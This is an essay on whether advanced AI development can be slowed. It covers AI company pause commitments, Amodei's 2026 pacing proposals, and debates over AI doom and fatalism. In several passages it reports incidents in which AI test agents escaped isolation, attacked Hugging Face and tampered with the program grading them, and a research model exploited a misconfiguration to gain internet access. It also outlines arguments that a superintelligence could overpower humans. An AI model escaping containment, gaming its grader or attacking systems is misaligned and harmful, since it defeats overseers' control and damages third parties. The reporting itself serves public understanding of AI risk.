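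AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Someone who copies a technology has designs to follow and already knows that it works. Innovation also tends to depend on a few cities with the right people and money, and these clusters usually do not just move abroad when regulation crushes them. If this is right, Mechanize's examples are a reason to stop advanced AI before anyone has it, and they count against any plan in which one responsible company builds it first and keeps it from the rest.

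### How closely the cases resemble AI

The cases differ in how much an army would want the technology, how easily outsiders could detect work on it, and how much it costs.

| | **Military value** | **Visibility** | **Cost** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA in 1974** | Small at first | Low, since any well-equipped laboratory would do | Low |
| **Human cloning** | Almost none | Low until a child is born | Low |
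| **Biological weapons** | Doubtful for a nuclear power, higher for others | Low, since vaccine plants look similar | Moderate |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Very high | Fairly high, since reactors, enrichment plants and tests are hard to hide | Very high |
| **Advanced AI** | Probably very high | High for large data centres, low for what they are computing | Very high, but falling for any given ability |

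Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI, and they are also the technology for which restraint took the most effort to maintain. Chips are at least as hard to make as enriched uranium, which is why treaty advocates want to control them. But Korzekwa notes that an inspector can soon tell when someone is building a nuclear plant, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. In that respect AI resembles biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in a huge programme hidden among ordinary laboratories. Unlike a warhead, a trained model is also software, so a thief can copy it.

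AI has more commercial value than any of the weapons in the table. No company earned trillions of dollars by selling those weapons to the public, so governments could limit them without opposition from an industry of that size or from voters who used the product every day.

An AI agreement may also have less room for failure. Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five is a considerable success, because the danger grows roughly with the number of countries that have the bomb. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, as pause advocates believe, an agreement that held as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still have failed several times. Such a treaty would delay superintelligence, though, and AI Impacts notes that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about fifty years.

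### Technologies that left no record

All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody noticed. Inventions leave patents, factories and museums, whereas a technology that a government or company quietly decided against may leave only a memo in an archive, or nothing. A list of 150 simultaneous inventions omits any that were never made. AI Impacts suggests that the break-up of America's telephone monopoly in the 1980s, which scattered the researchers at Bell Labs, may have prevented some inventions, but nobody can say which ones. People who judge from the surviving record will therefore tend to overestimate how hard technology is to stop.

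The search for cases of restraint is also biased. AI Impacts collected candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking other people, then chose promising ones to study. This is a sensible method for learning whether restraint ever happens, but not for learning how often it succeeds. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists possible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of these technologies may simply not have been worth having.

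Secret violations also leave few records at first. A historian surveying arms control in 1985 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, with some doubts about Sverdlovsk, while Biopreparat was secretly working on biological weapons in dozens of laboratories and factories. Another defector may reveal that some of the restraint people admire today also concealed violations.

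## Have AI developers behaved as if progress cannot be slowed?

Someone certain that nothing could slow AI would have no reason to promise to slow down, or to decide in advance when to do so. Leading AI companies have made such promises since 2018, and in 2026 two of them delayed some of their most important work. Promises and delays are usually better evidence of what people believe than their essays are, because they involve giving something up, although a promise requires little sacrifice until it has to be kept.

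### OpenAI's early promises

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if another project came close to building AGI first, and that project shared its values and took safety seriously, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It left the details for later, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

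In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. "Someone else will build it" is usually given as a reason to build AGI, but OpenAI used it here as a reason to stop. Someone still builds AGI if OpenAI keeps the promise, so a person who thought AGI inevitable could make it sincerely. OpenAI can also easily avoid keeping the promise, because it decides which projects share its values. It has continued to compete with Google and Anthropic, both of which say they take safety seriously.

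In 2023 OpenAI's leaders were more explicit about stopping AI development. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop AGI forever. That May, Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian report on their note, they argued that the benefits of superintelligence were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, more and more organisations were trying to build it, and it lay on the technological path that the world was already following.

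Yet in the same note they suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. So in 2023 they already believed that people could slow AI, and denied only that anyone could reliably stop it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic promised more than this in September 2023. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training whenever its models were becoming too capable for its safeguards. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. The company hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

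On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what several developers do. If one paused while the others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot promise to do alone.

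It admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". It was withdrawing the promise in case it later became too burdensome to keep.

Anthropic gave more practical reasons when it announced the change. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and they hadn't. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that a more powerful model is out before they finish. Governments had also done little, and some of the later safeguards were probably impossible for any single company to put in place alone. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves some credit for openly declining to do so.

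The reasoning is sound if the other developers' behaviour is taken as given, but Anthropic had made the promise partly to influence them. By its own account, it had at least got them to write similar policies. Withdrawing the promise presumably influenced them too. In the assurance game, a lab pauses only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, and in February 2026 Anthropic's rivals had reason to think it less likely to pause.

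An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| **Situation** | **What Anthropic promises** | **Does it have to delay?** |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
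| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two rows are conditional commitments. Through them Anthropic has in effect promised to join a general pause for as long as the danger remains, though it does not spell this out. If every competitor verifiably stopped, none would soon have a highly capable model, so Anthropic would be in the lead and would have to hold back until it could show that its own model was safe.

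But the appendix leaves out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are nearly level and one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, since a single careless competitor is enough to release it, and Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong. The policy does make it harder to use this excuse quietly. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because others are imposing similar dangers anyway, its board must explicitly approve the decision. The company must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic would still be relying on the race argument, but publishing this information is useful because outsiders can check whether the others really are as careless as Anthropic believes.

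The policy no longer required the company to pause, but still allowed it to. In April the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic 2026, list of revisions).

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had stated the condition more simply at Davos in January 2026, a month before the new policy came out, when he said he would back a pause if others joined it. Someone who means this faces a collective action problem and is not a fatalist. But Hassabis could expect that nobody would agree to a pause soon, so the statement committed him to very little.

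### Amodei asks for a slowdown

In January, Amodei called powerful AI inevitable and said that substantially slowing it was untenable. On 12 September, he asked the industry to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about how much caution the danger called for.

One was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. According to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one managed to run code on its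 systems. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the whole internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, nearly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic would do this whatever the others did.
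2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve unchecked. Governments would have to help, because competition law makes some agreements of this kind difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

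Amodei distinguished pacing from halting. Companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe. He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause, writing that slowing down in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He argued that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were worth studying, so an extra year or two would be well spent.

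These are reasons to think a slowdown is more desirable than before. In January, however, Amodei had mainly argued that a slowdown was not feasible, because the prize was so valuable and an agreement with authoritarian countries would be hard to enforce. The prize was no less valuable in September. He had a partial answer on enforcement, since evaluators inside a company can tell whether it is keeping an agreement, but China is unlikely to let American evaluators into its laboratories. The New Indian Express reports that he also took American-Soviet arms control treaties as a model for limiting self-improvement. But those treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, and nobody can observe from outside a company how fast its AI is improving itself.

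So he seems to have decided that a slowdown was worth attempting only after he decided it was necessary. People often do this. A man who has said for years that he has no time to exercise may find the time in the week after his first heart attack, because a lack of time was never really what stopped him.

The January essay was partly consistent with the later one, since it already proposed using a lead over China to build AI more carefully. Opinion in the industry had also shifted before September. In July, employees of the American AI companies signed an open letter asking their government to help develop ways of pacing AI. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 1,134 signatures, and *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) reports more than 1,300. Fist and Khan add that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, and that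 Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace" AI development.

### Rivals agree and governments do not

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, added their support.

They agreed on less than the headlines suggested. Two days later Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is hard to reconcile with the race argument he made to Musk in 2015. Musk soon qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports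 that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. His own record gives that view some support, since he signed the 2023 open letter for a pause and announced xAI less than four months later.

President Trump refused the next day, speaking to reporters in Ireland. Stanciuc quotes him as conceding that "we can put guardrails", but he also said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen. He later called the idea a hoax. Still, at the end of September the White House reached an accord with AI companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord encouraged steps on evaluators similar to his own. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

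David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to warrant it, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Garekar reports that Sacks also suspected they were worried about lawsuits, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks is right about what one company can do, and Altman said nearly the same. A company that waits for its rivals has made a choice, and should not call it a necessity. But several companies that want to slow down together do need permission, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. That is why Amodei wanted an exemption. A company that slows down alone also can't do much about the danger from the ones that don't.

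Chinese commentary was hostile as well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wanted America to slow down and also to keep advanced chips from China, so the Chinese government would naturally suspect that the slowdown was a way to keep China behind. The New Indian Express thinks that Amodei's essay describes the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the country behind tries to overtake, but that the model recommends a different remedy. The country behind stops trying to overtake when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and having fewer chips does not increase that fear.

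Trump's objection depends on what China would do if America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that America would probably keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, compared with Raschka's estimate of three, and that they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without American work to learn from. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and in some cases use smuggled chips or stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have to slow down too or do more of the research themselves.

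The comparison works best for a delay in releasing models, because China would then have less to copy. It works less well for limits on chips or research methods, which ChinaTalk expects would shrink America's lead. China could also close the gap faster if its researchers have been copying for convenience and could do more original work when necessary. Still, the argument weakens the assumption that China gains a month for every month America waits.

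### The charge of self-interest

Several critics thought the companies were asking for a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that companies often want regulation when it suits them. Anthropic would accept evaluators and then ask governments to impose them on everyone else, which would raise its rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they were good for business. Il Foglio complains that Amodei is both at once. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules will fall hardest on new companies, which cannot afford the lawyers and auditors.

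Trump had asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks, who was on Trump's side, accused them of wanting rules that would protect them from newer competitors. The same rules can hardly bankrupt an industry's leaders and also protect them from competition.

Il Foglio's article on the "vices and virtues" of the AI companies argues that admitting evaluators is a credible sign that Anthropic means what it says, because it requires the company to spend money and give up secrecy and freedom to manage its own affairs. The article does not count wanting the other two steps as proof of good faith, because they also bind Anthropic's competitors. That is fair, but a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would also want it to bind everyone, so wanting these steps does not prove bad faith either.

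Amodei's proposals target the few companies that train the most advanced models, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. A limit on self-improvement would restrain the leading companies first, because they have the best AI researchers to put to work, and would give the companies behind them time to catch up. An ordinary cartel does not help its competitors in this way. The critics have a stronger case on compulsory audits, because a large company can pay for them more easily than a small one.

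### The proposals of November 2026

In Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned his plan into five principles for a law. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to independent tests, and admit evaluators, and it would limit AI self-improvement and the general pace of progress. Common Dreams reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Regulators could also block a model's training as well as its release.

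He still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also said he believes people can build it safely, and that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, "we would stop".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. That would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but not the other two reasons. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose the pause and wishes he would say so. He also doubts that Anthropic would recognise the moment to stop, or act on it. The promise fits poorly with the February policy, in which Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Amodei could answer that if nobody can build advanced AI safely, a careful company does no good by taking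 part. But he would then be giving up the race argument in the worst case, because "someone else will build it" would no longer justify carrying on.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called on 22 November for common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. Altman and Brockman went further and wanted evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because even a system that shares human aims might escape control if nobody could understand it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence"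 than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should promise the same.

Their metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Pachocki admits the figures are hard to compare between companies, and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal relies on companies to agree among themselves, whereas Amodei wants a law.

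Even so, OpenAI's position has changed a great deal since 2023, when it did not think it desirable to stop AGI forever. Its leaders would now accept, at least on paper, never building superintelligence. Axios reported in November that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had also spoken in favor of keeping humans in charge. But agreeing that people should stay in control is much easier than agreeing which training run to cancel.

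### What the companies actually slowed

The main delays of 2026 were these:

| **When** | **Who acted** | **What they held back** | **For how long** |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The US government | Two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A couple of weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold in the middle of the month |
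| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

The June ban that Garekar describes applied to two particular models, so it doesn't show that a government can slow the research behind them.

The pauses at OpenAI did affect research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks. It did so after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs continued meanwhile. The company's new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

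Then in September a research model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's settings and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, including some OpenAI had not known about. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says OpenAI resumed training once it had closed these gaps. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

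OpenAI paused without waiting to see what its rivals would do, which a company that fully believed the race argument would not have done. But these pauses resemble an airline's decision to ground its planes after an engine fault. The airline does this so that it can keep flying, and its decision doesn't suggest that it doubts air travel.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because no accident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its models against theft and improve their behaviour, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to such work. Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If the finished model is also six weeks late, Anthropic will have given up roughly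 an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China.

The postponed model may not be so late in practice. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that better methods could make the delayed training run more productive. Anthropic had also announced two new models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown. Those releases are consistent with pacing as Amodei defined it, but they mean that a customer might not have noticed any difference.

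### Changed minds, an old condition, or strategy

The leaders of these companies may have changed their minds. They may always have wanted to slow down if others did too. Or they may be saying whatever suits their companies.

A change of mind best explains Amodei's conduct. Ten months after dismissing a slowdown, he delayed his own company's next model. He says what changed his mind, and the events he cites did happen. His views changed on the danger and on whether to try slowing down, but he still considers stopping infeasible.

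There is more evidence that the other companies had long been willing to slow down if others did. OpenAI's leaders proposed a collective limit on the growth of AI in 2023, and Hassabis offered to join a pause eight months before Amodei's essay. Amodei's rivals also agreed with him quickly, which fits an assurance game in which each had underestimated the others' willingness to slow down. This explanation is less convincing for Amodei himself. If he had only been waiting for others to join him, he would have done better to say so in January than to tell everyone that slowing down couldn't be done. Two of his three reasons against a pause would also still apply if everybody joined it.

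Anthropic had strategic reasons to look responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company raised $81 billion, in the largest share offering on record, eleven days before it announced the delay. The announcement therefore didn't put that money at risk, but new shareholders don't usually like to hear that the next product will be late. The employees who signed the July letter also mostly had nothing to gain from embarrassing their employers. Commercial motives probably affected the form of the proposals more than the decision to make them. For instance, OpenAI wants everyone to use a measure that it already relies on.

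The charge that developers are acting strategically also doesn't support the claim that nobody can slow AI. A cartel makes money only if its members can hold back production and keep outsiders from making up the difference. If Amodei and Altman are trying to form one, they must think companies and governments can slow AI. The critics who accuse them must think so too, since they would have no reason to object to a cartel that couldn't work.

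None of this shows that the companies would keep to a slowdown lasting years. The longest delay planned so far is about six weeks, and no competitor has yet tested it by pulling far ahead. Sambad English quotes Amodei as promising to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety by January. He would have to keep that promise while his rivals trained their next models, and while answering to shareholders he did not have when he first asked the industry to slow down.

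## Are the people who warn of AI catastrophe fatalists?

Critics also bring the charge of fatalism against people who warn that AI may kill everyone. In January 2026, Amodei advised readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He blamed sensational voices on social media in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left the subject politically polarised.

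AI researchers who thought disaster was certain might stop looking for ways to prevent it, but Amodei doesn't name anyone who believes this. He also complains that the people he has in mind called for extreme actions without enough evidence. If they did, they can hardly have been fatalists, because someone who thinks nothing can prevent a disaster has no reason to call for action. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei uses "doomerism" as an insult, and attributes the backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake.

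### One text from each camp

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev make the charge more systematically in *The Stories We Govern By*, which studies how stories about AI's risks narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They chose one manifesto-like text for each of three groups and compared the texts on the future they describe, who gains and loses, how AI fits into the history of science, and how much people can still change.

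They chose MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute first published in February 2025, to represent those who fear extinction, and a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen to represent accelerationists. Their third text was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI already does to disadvantaged groups. The table gives their reading of each text.

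| **Text** | **What happens by default** | **What people should do** |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI** | AI disempowers or kills everyone | Halt development worldwide |
| **Andreessen** | Technology and free markets make everyone better off | Keep governments from interfering |
| **DAIR** | AI entrenches existing inequalities | Resist locally and reform how researchers choose and fund their work |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three, but they call only MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", because MIRI treats extinction as virtually certain unless governments take drastic action soon. They acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for such action.

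The word "unless" makes this a poor description of fatalism, and "fatalism" was a poor description of Ellul's view in 1964 for the same reason. MIRI also states, in the heading of its last part, that a strong enough government response can avert the catastrophe. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard, almost anyone who predicts what will happen if people carry on as they are would be a determinist.

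They have a better argument when they object that MIRI leaves people only two options, a worldwide halt or extinction. A reader who believes MIRI about the danger but thinks a worldwide halt is politically impossible has nothing left to try. MIRI has not softened its position since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on how governments might respond to advanced AI compares four courses and concludes that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that course, countries build the means to monitor and restrict AI, then probably use them for a long halt.

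Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments make rules, watch the results and revise the rules accordingly. MIRI answers that people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them all. Both sides think governments have a choice. They disagree about whether the world would survive its first serious failure with superintelligence, which comparing manifestos cannot settle.

One passage in *The Problem* does sound fatalistic. MIRI thinks it could take several generations of researchers to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and finds it "extremely unlikely" that the world has that much time. But *The Problem* goes on to explain how governments could gain that time, using much the same controls as those in MIRI's draft agreement.

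The charge has more force against people who expect a gradual decline. Jedlička examines two such scenarios, one from *Gradual Disempowerment* and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other smaller harms build up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that in both scenarios the feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs or their influence usually organise, and the local votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small example. This is a good reason to doubt the scenarios as forecasts, but it doesn't make them fatalist, because describing what happens when nobody resists can be a way to persuade people to resist.

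### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published the best-known warning in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make an argument that AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, both lay out. It runs roughly as follows:

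1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, and nobody can read those numbers and tell how it will behave.
2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently. A chess program behaves as if it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones that developers intended. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, but what they inherited was a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.
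4. A superintelligence with strange goals would take resources that people need, without any malice. People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land.
5. People would lose the conflict, because a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody else understood.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die.
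7. Governments should therefore agree by treaty to stop all research that could lead to one.

The first six steps amount to a strong form of outcome determinism. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't predict how the disaster would unfold, but they think the result is easy to predict, just as anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without knowing its moves. They also think it makes no difference who builds the machine. MIRI writes that everyone would die whether the builder was a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. If so, Altman had no reason to care whether Google built it first, and Trump has no reason to care about beating China.

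Their determinism is limited, though, because the sixth step applies only to current methods and understanding. MIRI expects there are ways, in principle, to build AI without these defects. So the outcome depends on how people build a superintelligence, and a long enough delay could change it.

Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are too certain. AI developers can stop the process, test the results and make corrections, whereas natural selection had no engineer to do so. Companies could also use other AI systems to watch for signs of scheming, and researchers could use today's AI to make the next generation safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. They add that methods tested on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on AI that can, much as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. They assume a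 sharp break between the two kinds of AI, and Kraus is right that they don't show that there is one.

Kraus also doubts that the world would head into disaster without taking precautions. In the book's story, an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers conduct no real safety tests and no country has meaningful regulations. AI did help prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but by then OpenAI had halted its training twice to deal with security problems. This supports Kraus's view, although the precautions may still be too weak.

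In a later part of his essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accuses pessimists of mistaking a "vague conceptual argument" for proof. He says they assume that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Mowshowitz also quotes, that the number of goals is irrelevant, because an AI that wants a hundred things has as much use for resources as one that wants only paperclips. This answers the objection about single goals but leaves open Amodei's charge that pessimists are too certain.

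Even if the critics are right, they have weakened only the first six steps. A government that put the chance of extinction at 20% might still want the treaty.

### Why a warning is not a forecast

Step six is a conditional warning. Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, and on the same page they write that "its creation can yet be prevented".

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher at Stanford University, illustrates the difference with traffic forecasts in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020). The French service Bison Futé tells drivers when to expect heavy traffic so that some of them will travel at another time. If enough do, the roads stay clear. Nobody accuses the service of a mistake, because it described what would happen if drivers kept to their plans.

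People are less generous to those who predict the end of the world. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Dupuy quotes, thought it would be very unjust to mock them if the worst did not happen, because their being wrong "may have been their merit". If governments prevent superintelligence, the warning will remain untested, and many people will conclude that there was never any danger.

Some of the people who warn of AI catastrophe might be right, because a false alarm and a successful warning look much the same afterwards. Before the year 2000, engineers spent years correcting computers that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong. Countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. Countries could not be compared in this way if a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

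### How a conditional warning can discourage people

MIRI's leading researchers put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The overall chance depends on how likely governments are to respond. Suppose a worldwide halt would reduce the chance of extinction from 90% to 10%. The overall chance would then be 50% if a halt were 50% likely, and 86% if it were 5% likely.

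The 86% figure doesn't justify giving up, because each percentage point added to the chance of a halt lowers the chance of extinction by 0.8 points, however likely the halt was to begin with. Believing that nobody can raise the chance of a halt could justify giving up, but neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can.

Some readers reach a similar conclusion on their own. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, don't feel able to judge whether everyone would die. But they agree that fear of missing out is driving developers to act recklessly, and add that developers are reluctant to abandon something that has already cost billions. They are less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that people can change course. The book evidently did more to convince them that developers are racing than that the race can be stopped, which is a risk for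 anyone who describes a danger and the forces behind it so vividly.

Yudkowsky sometimes makes the condition sound certain too. Kraus quotes the book's statement that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". By itself this is harmless, since "at some point" allows for a long delay in which researchers might find safer methods. But Yudkowsky also told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. This forecast is unconditional, so to believe it, Yudkowsky must also be at least 99.5% sure that someone will build an AI capable of killing Roose.

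### "Death with dignity"

He had been even gloomier in April 2022, when he announced online that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to learn how to give AI the right goals "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". He published the post on April Fool's Day, but a colleague later explained, with his approval, that only its title and one of its answers were jokes.

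In the same post, Yudkowsky accepted the factual premise of the race argument but, unlike many developers, did not think it excused building advanced AI. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

He also ridiculed the idea that dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up. He wanted people to adopt a goal they could still make progress towards. Ladish summarises this goal in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* as maximising the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and their logarithm rises by the same amount each time they double, so going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

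Anything that raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds, so the same action is best for survival under the new goal, though the goal changes how much a small success seems worth. That matters to a researcher who believes the chance is tiny and is wondering whether to spend the next ten years on the problem or with her family.

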